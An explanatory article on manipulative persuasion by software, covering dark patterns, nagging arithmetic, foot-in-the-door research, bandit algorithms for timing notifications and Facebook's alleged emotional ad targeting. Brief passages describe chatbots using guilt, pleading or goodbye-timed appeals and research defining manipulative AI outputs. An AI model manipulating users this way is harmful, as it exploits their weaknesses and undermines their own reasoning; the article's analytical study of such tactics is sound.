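# Manipulative persuasion by software agents, and how it is detected and limited

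## What manipulative persuasion by software is

Persuasion by software is any attempt to use a program to change what a person believes or does without force. It becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning instead of engaging it. It can take many forms, from pop-ups and phone notifications to chatbots that act as friends, and most individual instances are small. For example, a free puzzle game might show a panel asking for access to the phone's contacts when it is first opened. The player taps "Not now". Two days later, the player clears a hard level, and the same panel appears over the falling confetti. This time the player taps "Allow", and the game sends several hundred names and phone numbers to the company that makes it.

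Nobody lied to this player or threatened them, but their agreement seems different from one they might have given after reading a plain account of what the company does with phone numbers. The episode involved nagging, which is repeating a request that a person has already refused or dismissed, and a dark pattern, which is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. The company got compliance, meaning agreement to a request, but the player's views on sharing contacts may not have changed.

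### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. It would be rational persuasion if the company truthfully explained in the game's panel that it matches the numbers against other players' accounts and then deletes them. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) instead keeps the word "persuasion" for open appeals to a person's own judgement and calls the wider category "influence".

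Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. The panel would be deceptive if it displayed a false statement that the game needed the contacts to save the player's progress. In both papers, deception is one kind of manipulation, so manipulation does not require a lie. Software can also manipulate someone with a true but unimportant fact by showing it at the right moment and giving it more weight than it deserves.

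Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. Susser and colleagues give the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She can argue that summer evenings bring more customers and so more commission, or she can offer overtime pay, and the staff can weigh up either and refuse. If she threatens to fire them, she coerces them, though they still understand what is happening and why they give in. The puzzle game would come close to coercion if it locked items the player had paid for until it received the contacts, but a player who has spent nothing can delete the app.

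Nudging is the hardest of these to classify, and which nudges count as manipulation remains unsettled. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the term for arranging a choice so that people predictably lean one way, without forbidding any option or changing the costs much. For example, a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level, or the game makes "Allow" large and green. Defenders of nudges point out that some arrangement is unavoidable, since one button has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) offers a counterexample: bumping into people is unavoidable on a packed subway car, but that does not entitle a job candidate to bump his rival out of the door.

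### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their shorter article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. They argue that once you know someone is trying to steer you, you can take that into account, and the decision stays yours. Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of you are tempting you, but they aren't manipulating you. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol because they know you will see them, that is manipulation, even if you end up making a better decision.

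Nagging is an awkward case for this account because it is very easy to notice, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it in a list of ten everyday tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. A teenager who begs every day for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the aim. Susser and colleagues answer a similar objection about blatant guilt trips by arguing that someone who cannot resist has been coerced, while someone who can resist but doesn't has simply been moved by bad reasons.

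That seems too hasty for software. When the panel appears for the eighth time, the player isn't being coerced, because "Not now" still works. Wanting the panel to stop appearing is also a good reason to tap "Allow". The problem is that the company created that reason by showing the panel repeatedly.

The hiddenness view accounts better for the confetti, since the player sees the panel but may take its timing for chance. Uber's messages to its drivers, which Susser and colleagues describe, were also partly open and partly hidden. When drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them that they were ten dollars short of some earnings figure. The drivers could read the whole message but might not notice that the figure was arbitrary or that the message played on a known human weakness for reaching goals. So on this view the game's timing may be manipulative while its repetition is not, which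 is an odd way to divide a single request.

Sunstein worries instead that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because people can roughly guess why the pictures are there, and an influence is hidden only when people can't make such a guess. Whether an ordinary player would guess why the panel followed the win is an empirical question, and the answer probably changes as people get used to the trick.

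If secrecy isn't required, the definition of manipulation needs to cover influence that weakens reasoning as well as influence that bypasses it. Taken literally, "bypassing" would exclude nagging, which doesn't switch off deliberation in the way that subliminal advertising is supposed to. If the word is stretched to cover every non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview becomes manipulation. The definition at the start therefore includes the words "or weakening", which cover someone who agrees to the eighth request because they are tired, but we still have to judge how much weakening is enough.

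Other philosophers base their accounts of manipulation on trickery or pressure. Trickery explains lies and misplaced guilt well, but not nagging. Pressure explains nagging, since each refusal burdens the target, but it explains little about well-chosen timing. Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" of 2025, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is meant to combine the two by defining manipulation as inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure produces an akratic choice, one that people make against their own better judgement. This fits a player who thinks sharing contacts is a bad idea and gives in anyway. It is a worse fit for a player who calmly decides that ending the requests is worth sharing a few hundred phone numbers. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure really works through akratic choice, and he doubts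 that any strict definition of manipulation will succeed.

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation in a way that can be applied to the text AI systems produce. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour, if it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if it is likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. The definition requires neither concealment nor intent. The last condition narrows it most, since a great deal of ordinary advertising would meet the other two. They concede that manipulation is hard to separate from other persuasion in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

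### Software that intends nothing

B.J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher, founded the study of computers as persuasive technologies and named it "captology". In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts. This definition requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Fogg argued that machines have no intentions of their own, so a computer counts as persuasive only when its intent comes from people. They may be the people who make the technology, someone who gives it to another person (a mother gives her son an electronic organiser, hoping he will become tidier), or a user who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating.

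Inherited intent works for the puzzle game if a designer chose to show the panel after a win. But a program may have selected that moment by testing a dozen different points and keeping the one where the most players said yes. In that case, the company intended to collect contacts, but no employee intended to catch players off guard. Inherited intent covers the aim but not the method, which is the part that looks manipulative.

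The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses almost exactly this kind of algorithm and describes several responses. One is that manipulation does not require intention. Another is that it does, so the algorithm manipulates no one. Some philosophers speak of manipulation in a looser sense, or of "manipulation-like" influence. Another response is that the influence is manipulative when the designer did not take enough care to keep the system from using manipulative methods.

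This makes little difference to the player, who sees the same panel at the same moment whoever or whatever picked them. That is a good reason to ignore intention when looking for manipulation, and to consider it, along with carelessness, when assigning blame. Research on AI systems mostly works this way, even where its wording still refers to intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason, but it counts manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics in a model's messages, whether or not there is any intention behind them. It also separates process harm, which every manipulative attempt does by failing to respect the person's own deliberation, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI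 Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

### What computers add

Fogg's *Persuasive Technology*, from the early 2000s, lists six advantages that computers have over human persuaders. Computers are persistent, so the panel asking for phone numbers can come back after every level for a year. Smashing Magazine's *The Ethics Of Persuasion* (2018) gives software-update reminders as an everyday example. Computers allow anonymity, and people may tell a screen what they would not tell an acquaintance. They can store, access and manipulate huge volumes of data, such as the time and circumstances of each earlier refusal. They can use many modes of communication at once, here text, sound and confetti. Software scales, so one design can reach a million players for little more than the cost of reaching ten. Computers can also be present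 everywhere, including places where a salesman would not be let in.

The list describes capacities but does not show that computers persuade better. In his 1998 paper, which does not contain the list, Fogg warned that experiments comparing computers with other media are a dead end because too many things differ at once. Chatbots have since added to these capacities. El-Sayed and colleagues point to tactics that change in real time with the user's replies, long interactions in which influence can proceed by small and sometimes unnoticeable steps, and the large number of conversations, which no human reviews.

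Later in his book, Fogg raises six ethical concerns. The novelty of a technology can mask its persuasive intent. Persuasive programs can exploit the good reputation of computers. They can be "proactively persistent". Computers also control the interactive possibilities. In the puzzle game, for example, the panel has buttons for "Allow" and "Not now" but none for "Never". Computers can affect emotions but cannot be affected by them. A friend who keeps asking will usually see the other person's irritation and feel awkward, which discourages further requests, but the panel has no such restraint. A present-day chatbot can detect irritation in what someone writes and soften its wording, but this change of tactic need not involve any embarrassment. The sixth concern is that computers cannot take responsibility.

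In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) agreed that if a slot machine with a gripping story empties someone's savings, the blame falls on its makers, its buyers and the gambler, never on the machine. They proposed eight design principles. Two rule out any outcome or motive that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion. Another holds creators responsible for every reasonably predictable outcome, which would cover many cases where an algorithm finds a tactic by itself, as with the confetti moment. Two more protect privacy. Designers must respect users' privacy as much as their own, and technologies that pass personal information to third parties need close scrutiny, as with an invented example of a doll that coaxes secrets out of children for their parents to read. The last three principles say that creators must not misinform, that they should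 disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal, and that they should never try to persuade people of something they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of.

The exception for disclosure is broad, since most persuaders think their goals are good. In *Analyzing the Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues (2007) dropped it from their shorter set of five principles. They applied the five to Amazon's "Gold Box", which once a day offered a customer ten discounted products and up to an hour to buy each one or lose the offer for good. They thought its motives and methods, including the time pressure, would probably be acceptable if Amazon hid none of them, and they worried more about the customer data. The principles are better at identifying lies and data leaks than pressure. To judge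 software that repeats a request until the person gives in, a designer can rely mostly on the golden rule and on considering how the same conduct would look in a human being.

### The working parts

The philosopher Anne Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying which feature of an influence prompts the charge, and then asking whether that feature is a problem. The puzzle game's request has five such features. The first is repetition, which means a player has to refuse every time but accept only once. The second is timing, or making the request when the person is most likely to agree. The third is learning, in which the software finds which moment or wording works, for players in general or for this player in particular. The fourth is emotional pressure, which is slight in the game, where the request draws on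 the player's joy, but can be much heavier when a chatbot that someone regards as a friend uses guilt or pleading. The last is data elicitation, which means getting a person to reveal personal information by asking, rewarding or building trust. This was the purpose of the game's request, but it can also support the other features, because what people reveal helps a program choose when and how to ask them next.

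## Repeated requests

When a puzzle game asks for access to a phone's contacts, agreeing is harder to undo than refusing. If the player taps "Allow", the game copies the contacts and has no reason to ask again. The player can switch the permission off later, but that doesn't retrieve the numbers the company already holds. If the player taps "Not now", the same panel can appear again the next day, giving them another chance to accept.

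Because of this asymmetry, repetition can pay even when hardly anyone agrees to a given request. Suppose each request has a probability p of getting a yes, and a player's earlier answers make no difference to the next one. The chance of a refusal is 1 − p, so the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the player agrees at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 3%, 97% of the players who see the panel refuse each time. After 30 requests, about 40% of players (0.97^30) have refused every time, and the other 60% have agreed. The company therefore gets the contacts of most of its players, although none of them has become more willing to share.

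That figure is too high for most real groups, because players differ. Suppose half of them agree 6% of the time and the other half never do. The average on the first request is still 3%, so the company can't tell this group from the first one by looking at a single day's answers. But 30 requests now get agreement from 84% of the persuadable half and none of the rest, or about 42% of everyone, and no number of requests can get past 50%. For any given average p, repeated requests get agreement from fewer people when p varies from person to person, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^n flattens as p rises.

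Differences between players also make the company's own data misleading. By the thirtieth request, most of the persuadable players have agreed and no longer see the panel, so most of those who still see it will always refuse. Fewer than 1% of them say yes, down from 3% at the start. No player's willingness has changed in this example, but an analyst might attribute the decline to annoyance.

### Fatigue, reactance and uninstalling

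Real people change as the requests go on. Fatigue can lead a player to dismiss the panel without reading it, or to agree just to be rid of it. Reactance, the resistance people feel when they notice pressure on their freedom to choose, makes a yes less likely. Some players will delete the game, which ends the requests just as agreeing does.

The table gives the percentage of players who have agreed after 1, 10, 30 and 100 requests. The rates are invented to show how much each assumption matters.

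| Assumption | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees 3% of the time | 3 | 26 | 60 | 95 |
| Half agree 6% of the time, half never | 3 | 23 | 42 | 50 |
| The 3% chance shrinks by a tenth of its value after each refusal | 3 | 18 | 25 | 26 |
| Everyone agrees 3% of the time, but 1% of refusals lead to uninstalling | 3 | 25 | 53 | 74 |

The share of players who agree is lowest when the chance of agreement shrinks steadily with each request. It levels off at about 26%, however long the company keeps asking, and nearly all of those players agree within the first 30 requests. Uninstalling lowers the share less, but the company also loses the players who uninstall. By the thirtieth request, 53% of players have agreed, 17% have deleted the game and 30% are still refusing.

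### The cost of one more request

Much of the advantage that Fogg saw in computers' persistence comes from the low cost of each request. Suppose a salesperson earns $24 an hour and a call takes five minutes. Each call costs $2, so with a 3% success rate the firm pays about $67 for each yes. It should stop calling when a yes is worth less than that. Showing a panel might cost a hundredth of a cent in computing, or a third of a cent for each yes at the same success rate. Even if only one request in ten thousand succeeded, each yes would cost a dollar.

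The main deterrent for the company is therefore the risk of losing players. If 1% of refusals lead to uninstalling, every hundred extra panels bring in three sets of contacts and lose about one player. The extra panels are profitable as long as a set of contacts is worth more than roughly a third of what the company expects to earn by keeping a player. They are more profitable still in an app that people can't easily leave, such as one that all their friends use. Caps on repeated prompts and legal waiting periods directly limit n, the number of requests. With only two requests per player, the 3% chance adds up to just 6%.

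### Hearing the same message again

Psychologists studied repetition long before apps existed, though they often repeated an argument rather than a request. In 1979, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published an experiment in which 193 students listened to a well-argued case for more university funding. According to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary on Florida International University's website, some students heard that the funding would not raise tuition fees, and others that it would add $70 a quarter. They heard the message one, three or five times and then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. Agreement was highest after moderate repetition and lower again after five hearings.

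The students also spent three minutes listing the thoughts they'd had while listening, and two judges sorted these into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. Unfavourable thoughts became rarer at first and then more common, while neutral ones kept increasing. The number of arguments a student could recall was almost unrelated to how far their opinion moved. Cacioppo and Petty proposed that a few repetitions give people time to see the force of an argument, after which boredom or reactance takes over.

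This experiment isolates repetition, since the number of hearings varied separately from the position argued. But the students had no request to refuse. A permission panel also contains very little argument to appreciate on a second reading, so the rising part of the curve may not apply. The falling part may not protect the player, who can think worse of the company at the eighth panel than at the first and still tap "Allow".

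A longer experiment didn't find the same curve. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, researchers varied how many adverts about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the adverts made people think more about the content and produced more reactance, but they didn't change attitudes or fatigue. Anger was the only response that grew with further exposures. If repeated panels work similarly, some of the resistance is there from the start and anger builds up with repetition, which matters to the company mainly if angry players leave.

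### Changing the request

Human persuaders often change what they ask for between attempts. The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested it in Palo Alto, California, in 1966, and Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* details their results. In their first experiment, with 156 housewives, a caller asked some of the women a few questions about household soaps. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could come into the home for two hours to count and classify its products. Of these women, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. The larger request was accepted by 33.3% of women who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, and by 27.8% of those who had only heard the survey described.

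About a third of the women refused the small request, and none of these agreed to the large one. Freedman and Fraser included them in the percentages, which Macmillan Learning thinks understates compliance among those who had said yes. It does, but including them also makes the comparison fair, since people who agree to a stranger's survey were probably more obliging to begin with. The refusers' answers don't fit the simple formula, in which a refusal has no bearing on the next answer, although the second request was also far more demanding.

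In the second, more famous experiment, researchers asked some residents to display a three-inch safe-driving sign in a window. Two weeks later, different researchers asked them to accept a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard, and 76% agreed, compared with fewer than 20% of residents who had received no earlier request. Among residents whose first request had involved a petition, or a sign about keeping California beautiful, 47% agreed.

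Later research has found smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between using the technique and compliance, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agreed overall, that would mean about 58% with the technique and 42% without it. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-products experiment for *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance had also dropped over the decade. It is hard to say how much of this reflects the technique and how much reflects a growing reluctance to let a group of strangers search one's home.

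The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that the person will refuse it, followed by the smaller request the persuader wanted to make all along. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues reported an experiment with 72 students at Arizona State University. Their helpers asked one group to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and just under 17% agreed. They first asked a second group to make a regular two-year commitment at a juvenile detention centre. After the students turned this down, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. A third group heard about both options together and could choose either, and 25% chose the zoo. Hearing about a bigger favour therefore explains only a small part of the effect. However, with 72 students split between three groups, the gap between 17% and 50% is only about eight people.

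This result has held up better. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 410 people on the University of Cologne's campus and found almost the same pattern (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, 2021). Genschow's account for SPSP, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, supports Cialdini's explanation of reciprocity, in which the persuader appears to have made a concession and the other person feels obliged to make one back.

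Dillard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 for the technique, and only when the second request came soon after the first. A later meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues separated what people promise from what they do, and found that the technique gets people to say yes. But the correlation for actual behaviour was 0.126, which was not statistically significant and which the University at Buffalo (2012) reported as a small effect.

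### What software can copy

On a screen, agreeing to a request is largely the same as carrying it out. A student who agrees to a zoo trip still has to turn up, but a player who taps "Allow" has already shared their contacts. A technique that mostly produces empty promises in person could therefore be more useful in an app, if it gets people to agree there at all.

Software can easily copy the foot-in-the-door sequence. The puzzle game might ask permission to send notifications in the first week and ask for contacts in the second. The sequence doesn't need a continuing relationship, since different researchers made the two requests in the sign study. The condition on the request's topic is harder to meet. Dillard and colleagues found that both techniques work only when the topic is prosocial, and a company's wish for phone numbers isn't, although the panel could describe it as a way to help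 friends play together.

Door-in-the-face probably depends more on a human relationship. A program can ask for the whole address book and then for just five names, but people have to believe that someone gave something up before they feel they owe a concession. They are unlikely to believe this of a panel with two buttons, but may believe it more readily of a chatbot that talks like a friend.

People can also persist by finding out why they were refused. O'Reilly's *Why persistence pays when asking for a favour* describes the approach of Franklin Boster, a professor at Michigan State University, which is to ask "Why not?" and then deal with the objections. This can be legitimate rational persuasion if the answers are honest. A chatbot can do this, but a pop-up can't because it can't take in an objection. A pop-up can still repeat the same question, which requires no relationship with the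 user.

### Nagging in interfaces

Harry Brignull, the designer who coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010, did not include nagging among the eleven types he listed. Gray, Kou and colleagues introduced it as a separate category in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018). They collected 118 examples, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and news outlets, and sorted them into five strategies: nagging, obstruction (making a task harder than necessary), sneaking (hiding or delaying information), interface interference (making some options more prominent than others) and forced action (requiring users to do something before they can go on).

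One of Gray and colleagues' examples of nagging is almost the same as the puzzle game's panel. Instagram asked users to turn on notifications and offered only "Not Now" and "OK", so users could not stop the requests for good. Google asked to collect anonymous location data at any time, even when no apps were running, and added a much smaller "Don't show again" box beside "Agree" and "Disagree". Gray and colleagues call the Google case more sinister. That judgement must rest largely on what Google was asking for, because the Instagram prompt was worse as nagging.

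Gray and colleagues' definition of nagging is also wider than the one used here. It covers any minor interruption that pulls users away from what they were doing, even if it happens only once and they haven't already refused, so it includes Uber's messages to drivers who were trying to stop work. Since the examples came largely from people who were already complaining about them, the collection can't show how common nagging is or how well it works. Gray and colleagues also observe that nagging can do well in usability tests, which helps explain why it survives. People can easily operate the panel, and a test of whether they can do so won't measure the effect of having already seen it seven times.

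*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested the effectiveness of dark patterns in the best-known experiments on the subject. Survey participants were offered a data protection and identity theft plan, and the researchers varied how hard it was to decline. The control group could accept or refuse. The mild version had no plain button for refusing on the first screen. The aggressive version added more screens, with a countdown before people could move on, and a confusingly worded final question. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards. Acceptance rates were 11% in the control group, 26% with the mild dark patterns and 42% with the aggressive ones, according to figures Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy agency. Less educated participants were more susceptible.

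The aggressive version resembles nagging, because a person who wanted to refuse had to keep refusing. But it also used delay, loaded wording and confusion, so how much of the rise from 11% to 42% came from repetition is unknown. The requests also all came in one sitting, whereas an app can spread them over a year.

When Strahilevitz counted everyone who dropped out of these experiments as having declined, acceptance fell from 42% to 37% in the aggressive condition and from 26% to 25% in the mild one, and stayed at 11% in the control group. Those figures imply that roughly one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version. The pressure still produced more agreements than it lost, though a real company would also have to count the value of the customers who left.

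Cookie banners are a more natural setting because people see them constantly. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had users install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the consent requests they saw. Even without dark patterns, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while purely visual changes had less effect. At such high rates, a website has little need to keep asking. If half of visitors agreed at each request, independently of their earlier answers, three requests would get consent from 87.5% of them.

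The extension varied the design of the requests, not how often a website repeated a request after a refusal. Users saw many banners, but a banner on a new website is a new request from a different company. To isolate the effect of nagging, an experimenter would randomly assign people to see a panel with the same wording and buttons once, three times or thirty times after a refusal, and count both acceptances and uninstalls. The experimenter would also have to control when the panel appeared, because thirty requests spread over a month will reach a person in thirty different situations, and some of the extra acceptances may come from good timing rather than from wearing the person down.

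## Choosing the moment to ask

A company can ask at better moments instead of asking more often. If it records when people say yes, it can save its requests for similar situations, as with the puzzle game's panel after a win.

### What makes a moment favourable

Designers often explain good timing with the *Fogg Behavior Model*, which Fogg developed after his early work on persuasive computers. According to the model, a behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt are present at the same moment. Motivation is how much the person wants to do something, ability is how easy it is for them, and the prompt is the cue to do it now. Harder actions need more motivation. Fogg had already discussed timing in his earlier book, using the term "kairos factor", after a Greek word for the right time to act.

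In the puzzle game, the panel is the prompt and responding takes only a tap, so the remaining factor is motivation, which changes from minute to minute. A player who has just won is in a good mood and may respond more favorably to whatever appears next. A player who is about to start the next level has to deal with the panel first. A tired person may tap the larger button without reading, and a distressed person may want anything that promises relief. Some companion chatbots time their appeals for when a user says goodbye.

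Fogg's model is more useful as a checklist than as a theory. Fogg says that when a behaviour doesn't occur, at least one of the three elements is missing, so it is hard to see what observation could count against the model. The model also treats all motivation alike. A player who taps "Allow" to find friends who play and one who taps it to get back to the game are both motivated enough to tap, but only the first wants to share contacts.

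### From signal to request

Software that chooses when to ask repeats the same loop. It collects signals, such as the time of day, the length of the session, the last few wins and losses, and the player's earlier answers. A model uses these to estimate receptivity, which is the probability that the player will respond if asked now. The program then sends the request or waits. It records what happens, including a lack of response, and uses the result to update the model.

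If the chance of a yes is 3% now and 9% after a win, the game should hold the panel back, unless the player is likely to quit before winning. Requests can also do damage. Too many push notifications, for example, can lead a user to switch them all off. To address this problem at Twitter, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, in *Is now a good time?*, used reinforcement learning, which chooses actions for their long-run reward, to decide when to send a notification. In an experiment on the live service, this improved user retention.

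The company's records don't show how people would have answered requests it didn't send. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had this problem when it messaged its couriers to ask them to work. If it messaged only the couriers its model already rated as responsive, it would never find out whether the others would respond too. People's behavior also changes over time. A student might answer every message in the holidays and none in term time. DoorDash's engineers therefore preferred a bandit algorithm, which tries several options, tracks which gets the best response and uses that one more often. It reserves some messages for people and situations on which it has little data.

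### Duolingo's sleeping, recovering bandit

The language-learning company Duolingo has published one of these algorithms in full, in Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles's paper *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020). The algorithm chooses among prewritten templates for the daily practice reminder and receives a reward when the user completes a lesson soon afterwards. Duolingo's data set for the paper records whether each user responded within two hours.

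Choosing a reminder template is harder than the standard bandit problem for two reasons. Some templates are "asleep", or unavailable, for some learners, for example because they mention a streak (a run of consecutive days of practice) that the learner doesn't have. Templates are also "recovering", which means they become less effective when people have seen them recently and regain their effect after a rest. Duolingo (2020) confirmed this novelty effect in about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days.

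Sleeping makes simple success rates misleading. Learners with long streaks usually practise whatever the reminder says, so any template reserved for them looks excellent. The algorithm instead compares like with like. For each template it takes m₁, the average response when it sent that template, and m₀, the average response when the template was available but it sent a different one. The score is the relative difference:

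s = (m₁ − m₀) / m₀

It then subtracts a penalty for recent use. If this learner last received the template d days ago, the adjusted score is

s* = s − g × 0.5^(d/h)

Here g is the full penalty, which applies immediately after use, and h is its half-life in days. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how learners forget words. Finally, the algorithm draws a template at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(s*/t). With a small t, it picks the highest-scoring template nearly every time, and with a larger t, it tries the others more often.

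This example uses invented numbers, with g = 0.04, h = 10 days and t = 0.01. Template A is a general reminder, B mentions a long streak, and C is a weaker general reminder that this learner has never seen.

| Template | m₁ | m₀ | Score | Days since last use | Penalty | Adjusted score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.4% | 10.0% | 0.040 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 30% |
| B | 30.6% | 30.0% | 0.020 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 62% |
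| C | 9.9% | 10.0% | −0.010 | never | 0 | −0.010 | 8% |

Template B's raw response rate is three times template A's, but almost all of that difference comes from who receives it. A is the better template on the relative score. However, A was sent yesterday, and the penalty for recent use makes B the most likely choice today. Without that penalty, A would have had an 88% chance of being sent again.

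In the field test, the algorithm raised Duolingo's daily active users by 0.5% and its retention of new users by 2%. The baseline was already strong, because Duolingo tested new templates and kept only the best in its pool. The effect on any one learner is tiny, but Duolingo counted tens of thousands of new learners who returned to their lessons. These results measure use of the app, not how much of a language anyone learned.

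The algorithm chooses which reminder to send, not when to send it. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) mistakenly cites it as a method for choosing delivery times. Duolingo sets the time by a much cruder rule, according to RevenueCat's *How to Time Reactivation Campaigns for Maximum Impact* (2025), an interview with Duolingo's head of retention. It sends the reminder 23.5 hours after the learner last used the app, on the assumption that someone who was free then will be free at about the same time the next day. If the learner stays away, the reminders continue for up to seven days and stop when they lose their effect. The same mathematics would also work for choosing among hours instead of templates. Hours when the phone is off would be treated as unavailable, and an hour used yesterday would be treated as less effective until some time had passed.

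### The same prediction in a health program

Some health researchers use these methods to send help when it is most useful. HeartSteps, an app developed by Predrag Klasnja, Susan Murphy and colleagues, encourages inactive adults to walk. In a six-week trial with 44 people, up to five times a day, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or did not. A suggestion increased the steps people took in the next half hour by roughly 14%, though the estimate is imprecise because the trial was small. The effect faded over the weeks. The app sent nothing while someone was driving, and participants could silence it for several hours. A later version used a bandit algorithm to choose the moments, based partly on how many suggestions the person had recently received.

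Bandit algorithms can also help answer a question the user has asked. *SleepBandits* (2020) presents an app for people who want to run experiments on their own sleep. The paper notes that standard advice to go to bed early may harm people whose body clocks run late, which is a good reason to let a program learn from the individual.

*Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) describes a hypothetical obese man who is trying not to snack between meals. His phone receives a text from the nearest doughnut shop exactly when he is least likely to resist. A weight-loss program could use the same location data and the same model to predict that moment, and send him the encouragement he signed up for.

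The two uses differ in purpose. The man chose the weight-loss program's goal himself, in advance and presumably with a clear head, and the program's message helps him keep to it, whereas the shop's message works only if he abandons it. The weight-loss program also counts a skipped snack as a success, while the shop's program counts a sale, so their models will diverge as they learn. Consent alone doesn't distinguish the two uses, because the man may well have agreed to receive the shop's offers.

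Duolingo falls somewhere between the two. Its learners decided to study a language, and a reminder to practise serves that decision. But the company also benefits from daily use itself, and a learner who has lost interest in Spanish will get the same message as one who forgot to practise.

### Offers at weak moments

In games, an obvious moment to sell something is when the player is about to lose. Candy Crush Saga gives players a fixed number of moves to clear a level. When the moves run out, the game offers a few more for in-game gold, which players can buy with real money. That moment has all three of Fogg's elements, because the player wants to finish, the purchase takes a couple of taps, and the offer is the prompt.

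Selling extra moves to a player who has just failed a level isn't manipulative in itself, since the moves are useless to someone who has already won. Umbrellas also sell best in the rain. But unlike an umbrella seller, who can't control the weather, a game company controls how hard its levels are. It could arrange for players to fail narrowly, and more often if they tend to pay. Calo argues that companies can trigger weaknesses in their customers as well as find them, and gives the example of casino slot machines designed to show near wins.

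The best-known allegation about moods concerns a leaked Facebook document that *The Australian* covered on 1 May 2017. SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017) describes it as 23 pages long and marked "Confidential: Internal Only". The document reportedly explained how Facebook could use posts, pictures and other activity to work out when people as young as 14 felt "stressed", "worthless" or "insecure", and mentioned moments when young people need a confidence boost.

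Facebook confirmed that the document was real but called the article misleading. *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), its public response, states that the company offers no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. According to the response, an Australian researcher did the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, nobody used it to target ads, and the data were anonymous and aggregated. Facebook admitted that the research had skipped its review process.

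Advertisers can use aggregated data to time their ads, even though the data can't identify a particular unhappy teenager. Calo's article opens with a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised companies to sell beauty products at these "prime vulnerability moments". Similarly, an advertiser who knows the hour when teenagers in general feel worst can book ads for that hour.

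The dispute revived in 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she alleges that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years at the company, and that it identified teenagers in a fragile state and sold access to them. She told the senators that a girl who deleted a selfie might then see ads for beauty products (Dataconomy, 2025).

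Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Meta, Facebook's parent company, that its 2017 denial appeared misleading. Grassley (2025) quotes messages in which Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or mood. The deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." The reply is awkward for the company but falls short of an admission, because the two men may have known of such targeting or only that advertisers could approximate it with ordinary tools. The exchange does show that they were less sure in private than the company's public statement suggested.

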